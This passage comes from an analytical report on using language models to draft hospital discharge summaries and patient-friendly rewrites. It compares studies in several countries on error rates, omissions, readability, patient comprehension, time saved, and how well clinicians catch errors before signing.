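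Some of the hallucinations were products of the experiment, which used notes with identifying details removed. In 15 cases the model filled a redacted gap with invented details. In another 11 it described specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, and in seven it made up advice about when to return to hospital. Excluding errors about redacted text, follow-up and return advice raises the error-free share to 47%.

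It is reasonable to exclude the redactions, because notes on a working ward don't have any. The invented follow-up is harder to excuse. The researchers note that much of it was appropriate for the patient's condition. But a GP who reads that a neurologist will see the patient has no reason to make a referral, and the patient may wait for an appointment that doesn't exist. The MHRA would treat software designed to suggest follow-up as a medical device, but GPT-4 suggested it by accident, despite an instruction to add nothing.

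The researchers' categories add up to 122 errors, most of them harmless or nearly so. The average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, but three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst, which scored 6, the model filled a redacted gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

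Excluding the redaction error, there were two serious omissions in 100 summaries. At that rate, an emergency department that discharged 50,000 patients a year would get about 1,000 drafts with serious omissions, before any clinician review. With only two cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. A single doctor did all the harm scoring, and the study had no doctor-written summaries for comparison.

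### The London study

Clinicians' summaries did much worse in a London study that Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes the method. The researchers took 1,294 real hospital stays. GPT-4o mini drafted summaries from the patients' records for about half, and the researchers used the clinicians' originals for the rest. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which came from the model. They approved 92% of the model's drafts with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

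The harm scores also favoured the model. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, gives the share that scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information:

| Section | Model (645 summaries) | Clinicians (649 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

More than a quarter of the model's drafts (26.2%) still reached that level. Oddly, if doctors approved 92% of drafts, at least 18% must have been both approved and given a high harm score. Perhaps a score of 3 meant something fairly mild, or these drafts needed only a small change to make them safe. Adding "allergic to penicillin" is a minor edit, but a doctor will make it only after noticing that the allergy is missing.

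### Why London and San Francisco disagree

The doctors' scores differ more between the two studies than the model's do. In San Francisco, the doctors' summaries averaged 0.36 for harm, or 36 points per 100 summaries, so at most 12 in 100 could have scored 3 or more. In London, 45.1% of the doctors' summaries scored that high. The same calculation for the model in San Francisco allows up to 28 in 100, which is close to its 26.2% in London.

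Either London's clinicians wrote far worse summaries or the reviewers scored harm differently. If the two scales were worded differently, that must explain some of the gap, but Yesil does not define the London scale. Even so, different wording could not explain why the model beat the clinicians in London, because the same twelve reviewers scored both.

The human-written summaries used as the baseline probably explain more of the reversal. San Francisco's came from hospitalists, doctors who specialise in looking after inpatients. London's came from ordinary clinical practice across five hospitals, where Yesil attributes omissions to fragmented records and time pressure. *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models* also fits this explanation. It found GPT-4 about as good as junior clinicians overall, and better at providing information.

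The two studies also assessed different text. Williams and colleagues looked at the account of the hospital stay, whereas the London reviewers scored the plan separately, and the clinicians did worst on the plan. A template that always includes a section for requested actions gives software an advantage over a hurried doctor who leaves that section nearly empty.

The London patients had a median age of 46 and a median stay of three days, so half of them stayed no longer than the shortest admissions in San Francisco. Short stays leave less to select from and fewer chances to omit something. In a Swiss study, *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, simpler cases consistently got better ratings. But short stays should also make summaries easier for doctors to write, so they can't explain the reversal unless doctors take less care over simple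 cases. They do give reason to doubt that the London result would hold for an 81-year-old with pneumonia, a fall and several changes of medication.

The difference in study design matters less. The San Francisco study compared two summaries of the same admission, so the patients were identical. The London study used different stays for the model and the clinicians, so one group could have been harder to summarise. But with about 650 stays in each group, only a large imbalance would produce a gap of 19 percentage points. A stronger model is also an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o mini is small and cheap.

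### A comparison in Groningen

The Dutch results fall in between. Mehri and colleagues compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments. Two clinicians rated each pair blind. The total scores were the same. The model did slightly worse on completeness, better on concision and about equally well on correctness.

The raters also said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'.

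Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course (the account of what happened to the patient), and nine lacked the management plan. One reason may be that the model wrote too little about long hospital stays. Its summaries were all between 68 and 176 words, while doctors' summaries ranged from 40 to 966.

The raters found no hallucinations, but they did not have the full patient record, so they could spot an invented fact only if it was implausible or contradicted the other summary. Mehri and colleagues note that GPs also read summaries without the full record. The study is therefore a fair test of how a summary looks to its reader, but a weak test of its accuracy.

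### Comparing drafts with tired doctors

People who favour these tools often compare them with doctors, who write discharge summaries when they are tired and short of time, sometimes for patients they have barely met. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* refers to more than fifteen years of research showing that conventional reports are often incomplete, late or without a workable plan. Supporters argue that since a hospital cannot have perfect summaries, a model's errors matter only if they are worse than the ones doctors already make.

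This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. It makes the emergency department figures much harder to interpret, because an error in 67% of summaries could be better or much worse than what doctors produce. If anything, the published comparisons may make doctors look too good, because they leave out summaries that doctors haven't finished. In the week that Mehri and colleagues studied, the Groningen hospital discharged 1,065 patients, and only 300 had a finished summary that the researchers could consider.

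The quality of doctors' own summaries varies, however. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, doctors' notes for colleagues taking over a patient scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's scored 4.52. For patient safety, the scores were 4.50 and 4.06. A hospital whose doctors write good summaries could end up with worse ones by adopting a tool that would improve summaries elsewhere, and it can't tell from a study done in London whether the tool would improve its own.

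Most of these studies also compare a doctor's finished summary with an uncorrected draft. A hospital would be choosing between a doctor's own summary and a corrected draft. A randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, made that comparison using simulated records, but only 17 eye doctors completed it. They also knew they were in an experiment, so they may have edited more carefully than they would at the end of a shift.

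The case for having language models draft summaries rests on doctors being too tired to write good ones, but the same doctors must then find the errors and omissions in a fluent draft. Writing a summary at least forces a doctor to go back through the notes. A doctor who edits a draft can skip that step and so miss the omission of a fact they would have remembered to include when writing from scratch.

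Errors from one model may also be more alike than errors from many doctors. If Epic's tool tends to leave out pending tests, it could do so on every ward that uses it, whereas one forgetful doctor affects only that doctor's patients. Once someone finds a shared fault, it is easier to correct, since one change to the prompt can fix it everywhere. Mehri and colleagues raise the possibility that reviewers will gradually get worse at checking drafts, because junior doctors learn clinical reasoning partly by writing summaries and may get less practice.

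Comparing software with doctors' own error rates doesn't support a lower risk rating for administrative uses. Doctors also miss strokes and misread scans, so the same argument would apply to diagnostic support. The comparison can justify using either kind of software where it outperforms doctors, but not examining one kind less closely than the other.

### Drafts on working wards

Stanford piloted MedAgentBrief for ten weeks in 2025 on a 24-bed unit. The unit's 11 doctors received drafts by email each morning, which they could edit, use or ignore. The researchers' own summary of the pilot, *MedAgentBrief*, reports that the doctors used 219 of the 384 drafts for discharged patients (57%) and edited the text.

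They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. That last draft recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course. The oral antibiotics were meant to prevent a separate problem, but a GP could have thought the original infection still needed treating. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

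Doctors reported hallucinations in 2% of Stanford's drafts, compared with 42% in the emergency department study. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Stanford used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added a checking step, and had no redacted gaps in its notes for the model to fill. But Stanford may also have missed more errors, because it relied on what busy doctors chose to report, while the emergency department study had two reviewers looking for errors.

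The same problem affects the omissions. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers as writing that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". This is bound to be true, because the 25 omissions are the ones physicians identified, and any they overlooked would not have been counted.

A draft can also remind a doctor of details she might otherwise leave out. Liang found the summaries most useful for patients with long, complicated stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission, but the GP needed to know about it.

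The Groningen hospital later gave staff the Epic tool to generate drafts they could edit. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, followed 21 trainee doctors and four physician assistants over nine weeks, during which the software generated 379 drafts. The staff copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could trace the model's text in only 29.1% of the final summaries. The staff may have rewritten much of the copied text or deleted it. Heavy rewriting would be good for safety but would take time.

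Results from a pilot also may not apply to the product a hospital ends up using. Stanford kept MedAgentBrief running for another six months, then turned it off in April 2026 because the supplier of its health record system was about to introduce a similar tool. Stanford's researchers now plan a system for evaluating suppliers' products.

### Time saved and time that clinicians say they saved

Doctors who use these drafts generally feel that they save a lot of time. In Groningen, 86.9% of users reported spending less time on documentation and 60.9% reported less administrative work, which would match 20 and 14 people out of 23. Nadalini and colleagues report no measured time saving and write that time is still difficult to measure accurately. UMC Utrecht, another Dutch university hospital, says doctors in its first pilot saved up to 20 minutes per letter.

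Stanford had both kinds of evidence, because its record system logged how long doctors spent on each summary. The gap was large.

| Hospital | Measured time | What clinicians or the hospital said |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Five of seven doctors were faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary; two were slower, by up to 1.5 minutes | About two-thirds felt they saved time; nearly a third estimated more than 15 minutes per summary |
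| Groningen | None | 86.9% of users reported spending less time |
| Kyoto (simulated records) | 59 seconds less per summary, a difference that could be chance | Not applicable |
| Utrecht | Method not stated | Up to 20 minutes saved per letter |

Even if every one of Stanford's 384 discharges had saved 2.9 minutes, the total would have been under 19 hours over ten weeks, shared among 11 doctors. Saving 15 minutes per discharge would have come to 96 hours, so a hospital that planned its staffing around the doctors' estimates would greatly overestimate the time saved.

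The Kyoto result is compatible with anything from a saving of about two and a half minutes per summary to a loss of about half a minute. The doctors there took longer over referral documents when they started from a draft. However, Mehri and colleagues cite an emergency department study in which editing drafts written by software substantially reduced documentation time. Emergency notes tend to cover hours instead of days, so there is less to check.

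Stanford's researchers think the doctors' estimates were too high because correcting a draft feels easier than writing from scratch. The doctors' average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 over the pilot, but a separate measure of mental workload did not change significantly. Of the ten doctors who answered both surveys, two had higher burnout scores afterwards. The pilot had no comparison group, so other changes on the unit during those ten weeks could have contributed to the results.

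The small measured time saving may be partly a good sign, because checking a draft against the notes takes time. If Stanford's logs had shown summaries taking two minutes instead of fifteen, the most likely explanation would have been that doctors had stopped checking the drafts.

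## Rewriting discharge documents in plain language for patients

Patients are less likely than GPs to notice a mistake in a discharge summary, and they may act on it the same evening. Rewriting the summary for them therefore carries some risk, even though it looks like the easiest writing task that hospitals give to language models. A doctor has already chosen the facts and signed the document, so the software only has to change the wording.

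### A finished source and a reader who cannot check it

Patients need discharge documents that are easier to read than the standard ones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which up to 88% of discharge instructions were too difficult for their readers. Few wards have the staff time to write a plain-language version by hand.

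The software works from one document instead of five days of notes, drug charts and test results. A reviewer can compare the rewrite with the original, which the GP still receives.

Suppose Mrs Harker also has type 2 diabetes, and her discharge summary includes this instruction:

> Continue metformin twice daily with food. Withhold during vomiting or diarrhoea and resume once eating and drinking normally.

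The software turns it into this:

> Keep taking your metformin twice a day with food. It helps to control your blood sugar.

The rewrite is friendly, and both sentences are true, but it leaves out the condition. If Mrs Harker catches a stomach bug, she will keep taking metformin while she is dehydrated. The drug can then build up in her body and, in rare cases, make her blood dangerously acidic. Her GP would know to stop it, but Mrs Harker has no reason to suspect that an instruction is missing.

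Simplifying makes this kind of loss likely, because conditions and exceptions account for much of the length of medical instructions. The rewrite also explains to Mrs Harker what metformin does, which the summary doesn't. Patients need such explanations, so a useful rewrite has to add information that isn't in the record. Some rewrites also add lifestyle advice.

A rewrite also goes straight to the person who takes the tablets, with no GP or pharmacist in between.

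### What readability scores measure

Researchers often measure readability with the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached. The usual target for patients is grade 6, or about age 11 to 12. The formula uses only the lengths of words and sentences:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The metformin instruction in Mrs Harker's summary has 18 words, two sentences and 35 syllables. This gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.9 (0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 1.944 − 15.59). A safer rewrite would add two sentences: "Stop taking it if you are being sick or have diarrhoea. Start again when you are eating and drinking normally."

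| Version | Grade |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 10.9 |
| Rewrite without the condition | 3.0 |
| Rewrite with the condition | 4.6 |
| Rewrite with the condition, but "Keep taking it" instead of "Stop taking it" | 4.6 |

The rewrite that leaves out the condition gets the best score, and the one that gives the opposite advice scores the same as the correct one.

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) covers more of what makes a text understandable. A reviewer marks the text against up to 19 criteria for clarity, organisation, layout and visual aids, and the score is the percentage of applicable criteria that the text meets. But the reviewer doesn't compare the text with its source, so a rewrite that omits the metformin condition could still score 100%.

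Readability formulas can also miss real improvements. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Turin in which GPT-4 rewrote an invented discharge letter about a patient with chronic lung disease. The rewrite and the original scored almost the same on an Italian readability index (48.6 and 49.9), but the median reader answered four out of five questions correctly after reading the rewrite and only two after reading the original. The researchers suggest that the index may not capture better organisation.

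It therefore helps to separate four outcomes:

- **Readability** is how easy the text should be, according to a formula or checklist.
- **Felt understanding** is how well readers think they have understood it.
- **Tested understanding** is how well they answer questions about it.
- **Health after discharge** includes whether patients take their medicines correctly and stay out of hospital.

Mrs Harker could find the faulty rewrite easy to read, feel sure she understood it, answer every question about it correctly, and still take metformin when she shouldn't.

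### The New York study and its unpublished sequel

Zaretsky and colleagues at NYU Langone Health believed theirs was the first study of a current-generation model rewriting real patients' notes. They randomly sampled 50 discharge summaries from June 2023. After consulting the hospital's patient and family council, they chose a one-page question-and-answer format. Doctors then spent six weeks testing hundreds of versions of the prompt on GPT-4.

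| Average | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,520 words | 338 words |
| Reading grade | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| PEMAT understandability | 13% | 81% |

Two of the researchers scored understandability themselves, and no patients read the rewrites as part of the study.

Twenty-five junior doctors compared the rewrites with the originals, and two doctors reviewed each rewrite. They rated the rewrite completely accurate in 54 of the 100 reviews and entirely complete in 56. They raised a possible safety concern in 18.

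Omissions were the most common problem, accounting for 24 of the 46 reviews that found an inaccuracy. Four involved hallucinations, and only one of those raised a safety concern, because the rewrite gave chest pain as the reason for admission when it was not in the original. The other 17 safety concerns involved omissions or other errors. One rewrite mentioned "water pills for heart problems", which a reviewer thought might sound like a flare-up of heart failure, although the patient was only restarting their usual medicines.

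The figure of 18 in 100 is a share of reviews rather than documents. Each of the 50 rewrites had two reviews, so between nine and 18 rewrites (18% to 36%) worried at least one doctor. A later review, *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department*, states that up to 18% of earlier models' discharge materials contained potentially harmful inaccuracies. If that figure comes from the New York study, it may be too low. The review adds that newer models have reduced the risk.

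The doctors' disagreements also suggest that clinician review may be unreliable. Two doctors reading the same pair of documents agreed only 48% of the time on whether the rewrite was completely accurate, roughly what chance would produce. Some may have been stricter than others about trivial details, but checking a one-page rewrite against a finished source still seems to be harder than one would expect.

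Zaretsky and colleagues blame many of the omissions on their prompt, which they designed for readability. They worry less about omissions than about hallucinations, because patients can also see the original summary. That gives some protection, especially if a relative or pharmacist reads both. But patients who need the rewrite are unlikely to find a missing instruction in 1,520 words of medical language.

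The rewrites in the NYU study also left out much of the riskiest material. NYU puts instructions for patients in a separate document, so the rewrites mainly explained why the patient was in hospital and what happened there. The study would not have covered a rewrite of Mrs Harker's metformin instruction. Another early study, *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, set out to test instructions about medicines, further actions and appointments.

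Jonah Zaretsky, the lead author, told Relias Media in *Artificial Intelligence Can Help Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries* that the team hoped to test the rewrites with patients. NYU Langone Health has since done so in a randomised trial, registered as NCT06711458. The registry entry, *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, lists the trial as completed with 61 patients. One group received discharge instructions generated by GPT-4 and the other received standard ones, and everyone knew which they had. NYU Langone Health last updated the entry in June 2025 and does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

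### Whether patients feel that they understand more

Patients consistently feel that they understand simplified documents better. *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (The ASCO Post, 2025) describes the results of a trial at the Technical University of Munich, which Philipp Prucker, Felix Busch and colleagues published in *Radiology*. The trial covered radiology reports rather than discharge summaries, and its participants were 200 cancer patients who had just had scans to see how their disease was progressing. The researchers assigned them alternately to a standard report or one simplified by Llama 3.3, an open model.

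Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and average reading grade level fell from 13.7 to 8.9. Patients had about 13 times the odds of rating their comprehension higher with the simplified report. These self-ratings don't measure whether patients understood the scan correctly.

Radiologists had to review every simplified report. They found factual errors in 6%, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. The ASCO Post adds that 4% were severe "in both cases", meaning factual errors and omissions. This must mean 4% of all the simplified reports, since 4% of so few errors would be less than one. Between 4% and 8% of the reports therefore had a severe error or omission, depending on how much the two groups overlapped.

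Without the radiologists, a few patients in every hundred could therefore have received a seriously wrong or incomplete account of their cancer. They might have felt as well informed as the other patients, because nothing in a fluent report would have alerted them to the mistake.

Patients and experts can also disagree about which version is better. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, representatives of older patients preferred a model's simplifications to professionals' on every measure, but both expert reviewers rated the human versions more complete. The representatives' preference is good evidence about tone and length but weak evidence about completeness.

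Some hospitals give patients a simplified document shortly before they see a doctor. This is safer than having them read one at home after discharge, because they can find out during the consultation if they have misunderstood something. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials of this approach in neurosurgery in Dresden, with medical staff validating the translations first. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that patients who received such summaries described better interactions.

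Doctors' opinions are a poor substitute for patients' own answers. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) describes a Stony Brook University study in which doctors compared summaries by GPT-5.2 with human-written ones for 60 long hospital stays. The doctors preferred the model's summaries 95% of the time and judged them easier to communicate to patients. They also found fewer clinically relevant omissions in the model's summaries, but no significant difference in potential harm.

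Those results are encouraging for a newer model. But the summaries were for clinicians and no patient judged them, so the study is better evidence about drafting summaries than about rewriting them for patients.

Language models don't work well as stand-ins for patients either. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models' simulated answers with those of 99 members of the public. All four models tended to overestimate how easily people could find information. For three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted with near certainty that readers would identify particular facts, but most people answered that the information was unclear or that they didn't know. A hospital that tested its rewrites this way would probably approve some that patients could not follow.

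### Whether patients do better when tested

Three research groups have asked people questions about original and rewritten documents, and all three found that the rewrites helped.

| Study | Readers | Measure | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 553 patients | Average correct answers, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Turin, general public | 341 adults | Median score, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Turin, students | 791 medical and nursing students | Median score, out of 6 | 3 | 4 |
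| Tübingen | 48 patient actors | Key points fully reported | 38.5% | 45.7% |

*A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Duke University in North Carolina in which each patient read four discharge summaries, two of which GPT-4 had rewritten. The summaries described pneumonia, heart failure, a diabetic emergency and a stroke. After each one, patients answered multiple-choice questions about why the person was in hospital, what happened there, which medicines they needed and why they needed follow-up. Patients scored better on the rewritten summaries, even though their average reading time fell from 324 seconds to 158.

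Kumar and colleagues also found a gap between how well patients thought they understood their summaries and how well they did when tested. After reading the original summaries, patients rated their understanding at an average of 12.6 out of 16 (79%), but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that people often don't realise what they have missed. With the rewrites, patients' ratings of their own understanding rose by 18% and their test scores by 61%.

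Simpler words were probably not the main reason. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025), a summary of a talk by two of the researchers, reports that they came to prefer rewrites that explained concepts and their implications to ones that only avoided jargon.

The rewrites most helped groups that tend to have more trouble with health information. In a preliminary analysis that accounted for other factors, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than white patients on the original summaries and 0.22 points lower on the rewrites. But 2 Minute Medicine reports that only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the study, and that those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. The dropout rate is unlikely to explain the overall improvement, because each patient read both kinds of summary, but it leaves doubt about how much the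 rewrites would help people who give up on a long questionnaire.

In Turin, readers without a healthcare background gained the most. Their median score rose from 1 to 3.5, slightly above the 3 that people with a healthcare background scored on the original letter. The rewrite did not help people find the follow-up date, probably because the original already stated it clearly. Bert and colleagues assigned the letters by whether a reader's age was odd or even, which is less reliable than randomising. About a quarter of the people in the public study left before finishing the questions.

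The gain was smallest in Tübingen, where the test was the most demanding. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) recruited actors who play patients in medical training. Each read an ordinary discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order, and answered open questions. Doctors had listed 24 safety-related points for each of three letters, which covered high blood pressure, diabetes and diabetic kidney disease.

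| Points fully reported | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Follow-up and organisation | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |

The improvement for medicines is large, and information about medicines is the most likely to prevent harm. One likely reason for the improvement is that the original letters listed medicines in a condensed table, while the rewrites explained what each drug was for. The small difference for lifestyle could easily be due to chance.

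Even with the rewrite, readers failed to report 24.3% of all points, compared with 34.8% for the original. They could scroll back through the letter while answering, so the omissions weren't due to poor memory.

Preventing complications was the weakest area, where readers of the rewrite missed 37.3% of the points. Many of these points require readers to connect a symptom with an action, such as recognising low blood sugar and knowing what to do about it. Readers also struggled with the risk that dehydration poses to the kidneys. Holderried and colleagues add that in their earlier work GPT-4 also had more trouble rewriting this kind of information. Mrs Harker's metformin condition is a typical example, so the software may garble it, and patients may miss it even when the rewrite includes it.

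### What the tests leave out

Comprehension tests can hide omissions. GPT-4 left out five of the 72 points in the Tübingen letters, and Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the main results for both versions. Counting them as missed by everyone who read the rewrites would have raised the share of unreported points from 24.3% to about 30%. The researchers also analyzed all 72 points and found the same overall pattern.

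The medication figures suggest that a few omissions wouldn't cancel out the benefit. Readers of the original fully reported 50.8% of its medication points. If readers of a rewrite fully report 66.9% of the points it contains, the rewrite could omit up to 24% of the original's points before its readers reported fewer. Omitting five points out of 72, or 7%, is well below that limit.

This is a good argument for rewriting, but it gives every point equal weight. A patient who learns what three tablets are for but misses one warning has gained two points overall and may still be worse off. A hospital could reduce that danger by having reviewers check conditions, warnings and dose changes first.

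The tests also used few documents, at most 13 rewritten ones across the three groups. The Duke researchers had selected prompts that produced the most readable and comprehensive versions. The results show what a good rewrite can do for readers, but not how often software produces one. The New York study is more informative about errors because it covered 50 ordinary summaries, but it didn't test anyone's understanding.

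Nobody in the three studies was reading about their own hospital stay. A patient who has just come home may be in pain, frightened or short of sleep. Holderried and colleagues expect real patients to understand less of both versions, though they think the rewrite would still help. Their actors were also unusually well educated: 24 of the 38 whose details survived a data loss had a university degree. A paediatric trial found no change in real families' understanding, which is some reason for caution.

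### Health after discharge

Evidence of improvement is strongest for the outcomes that are easiest to measure:

| Outcome | Has it improved? |
|---|---|
| Readability | Yes in New York and Munich; no clear change in Turin |
| Felt understanding | Yes at Duke and in Turin and Munich |
| Tested understanding | Yes at Duke and in Turin and Tübingen, though not with readers' own documents |
| Health after discharge | Not shown in any of these studies |

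Plain-language rewrites may also improve health, though the evidence is indirect. Holderried and colleagues cite a review that linked better communication at discharge with fewer readmissions and more patients following their treatment. Bert and colleagues cite research in which more readable summaries led to fewer phone calls and readmissions. But patients who understand a letter better will also follow its mistakes more closely, so these benefits depend on an accurate rewrite.

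The question would be difficult to settle by measuring readmissions. If 15% of patients normally return to hospital within a month and rewrites reduced that to 12%, a trial would need about 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The New York trial had 61 patients in total.

Medication mistakes at home would be a more practical measure because they are common and a rewrite can affect them more directly. Holderried and colleagues cite a study in which 49% of patients experienced at least one medical error after discharge, most often involving medicines, tests or follow-up. A pharmacist could phone patients a week after they leave, ask what they are taking and when they plan to stop, and compare their answers with the original discharge summary, since the rewrite may have left out instructions.

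## Whether clinicians catch errors before signing

Clinician review is one of the main reasons for rating administrative uses as lower risk. Hospitals need to know how many errors remain after a clinician signs, but very few researchers have measured this. Most studies of drafted documents count the errors in the draft instead.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead clinicians to miss errors. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, also describe automation complacency, in which people become less inclined to check a system's output at all. Doctors who use drafting software review text instead of writing it. Gong and colleagues argue that people find it hard to keep up this kind of monitoring, especially when the text is grammatical and polished.

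Readers often treat bad writing as a sign of possible error. If a discharge summary contains a garbled sentence, the GP may ring the ward to ask what it means. A language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, so its mistakes lack that sign. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a trial in which well-structured prose persuaded acute care doctors to act on invented research. The trial is better evidence that fluent writing persuades doctors than that they will miss errors in paperwork, because they can check a discharge summary against the patient's notes. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (2025) notes that medical jargon also often hides errors, even from experienced practitioners.

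Automation bias is harder to show as the reason errors get through, because doctors may be poor proofreaders of anything they didn't write. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of clinicians using AI, and none had measured automation bias or complacency with a validated instrument. A proper test would put the same wrong statement into two drafts and tell doctors that a colleague had written one of them.

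Diagnostic support has the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model impaired the diagnostic reasoning of clinicians who knew a good deal about AI. No one seems to have directly compared how well clinicians check paperwork with how well they check suggested diagnoses.

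### A trial in a children's emergency department

The most direct test of clinician review so far took place in a paediatric emergency department. The study was posted as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026, and Yesil (2026) reports the results in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from standard templates, while a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's for doctors to review. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 with model drafts and 59 without.

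Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), which looks like careful review. How much they caught depended heavily on the type of error:

- The model made 22 additions that the child's record did not support, and doctors removed 18 of them (82%).
- The model expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors corrected only six (27%).

That left 20 errors in 58 signed documents, or about one for every three documents. The numbers are small, so the true catch rate could be from about 60% to 95% for additions and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations, but these ranges don't overlap.

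Yesil's explanation is that doctors easily spot claims with no support in the chart but skim past a plausible misreading of shorthand. Suppose Mrs Harker's doctor writes "known MS", meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the software expands it to "known multiple sclerosis". A doctor who hadn't heard that she had multiple sclerosis might check the notes, find "MS" and feel reassured. The same check would expose an invented follow-up appointment, because nothing in the notes would resemble it.

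The errors left in the final records seem to have been mild. The researchers rated no discrepancy in any of the 117 records as seriously consequential, which supports the premise that administrative errors tend to be less severe. But finding no serious discrepancy in 58 model-drafted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would be far too high for a busy department.

Families understood the two kinds of document equally well, with a difference in scores of −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The researchers measured whether a family's understanding matched the record. If they used the signed record as the standard, parents who repeated a wrong diagnosis from it would have been scored as understanding correctly.

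The trial took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's long-term health. About a quarter of the children who entered it were missing from the analysis.

### What the catch rates do to expected harm

In the earlier example of the harm formula, the invented summarising tool made 2,000 errors in 100,000 summaries, and clinicians missed 30% of them. The trial's catch rates can replace that guess, with everything else unchanged:

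| | Only unsupported additions | Equal numbers of each | Only wrong expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share caught | 82% | 55% | 27% |
| Errors missed, out of 2,000 | 364 | 909 | 1,455 |
| Expected harms, if 1% of missed errors cause harm | 3.6 | 9.1 | 14.5 |

The hypothetical diagnostic tool causes five harms. The summarising tool causes fewer than five if all its errors are additions, and almost three times as many as the diagnostic tool if they are all wrong expansions, even though the number of errors is the same. A hospital that knows only the total number of errors in its drafts can't tell which result is closer to its own.

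In the table, both kinds of error count as equally dangerous once missed, though they may not be. An invented instruction to take a drug is probably worse than most misread abbreviations, but it would have to be four times as likely to cause harm for the two kinds to do equal damage overall.

Yesil gives no catch rate for omissions, which are the most common error in several studies of drafted documents. If doctors caught only one omission in ten, 2,000 omissions would lead to 18 harms. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, though omissions are hard to notice.

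Review affects total harm much more than it affects risk per use. Even if nobody checked its output, the summarising tool would cause harm in one of every 5,000 uses, compared with one in 200 for the diagnostic tool. In this example, the lower rating per use depends mainly on the assumption that only 1% of missed errors cause harm.

### Edits that remove useful information

A doctor reviewing a draft can delete something the next clinician needs, but the formula only accounts for the errors that review removes. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors worked on 50 cases. The researchers compared 300 notes written by the doctors alone, 300 drafts by a language model and 300 notes written by the doctors with the model's help. Evaluators scored them from 1 to 5.

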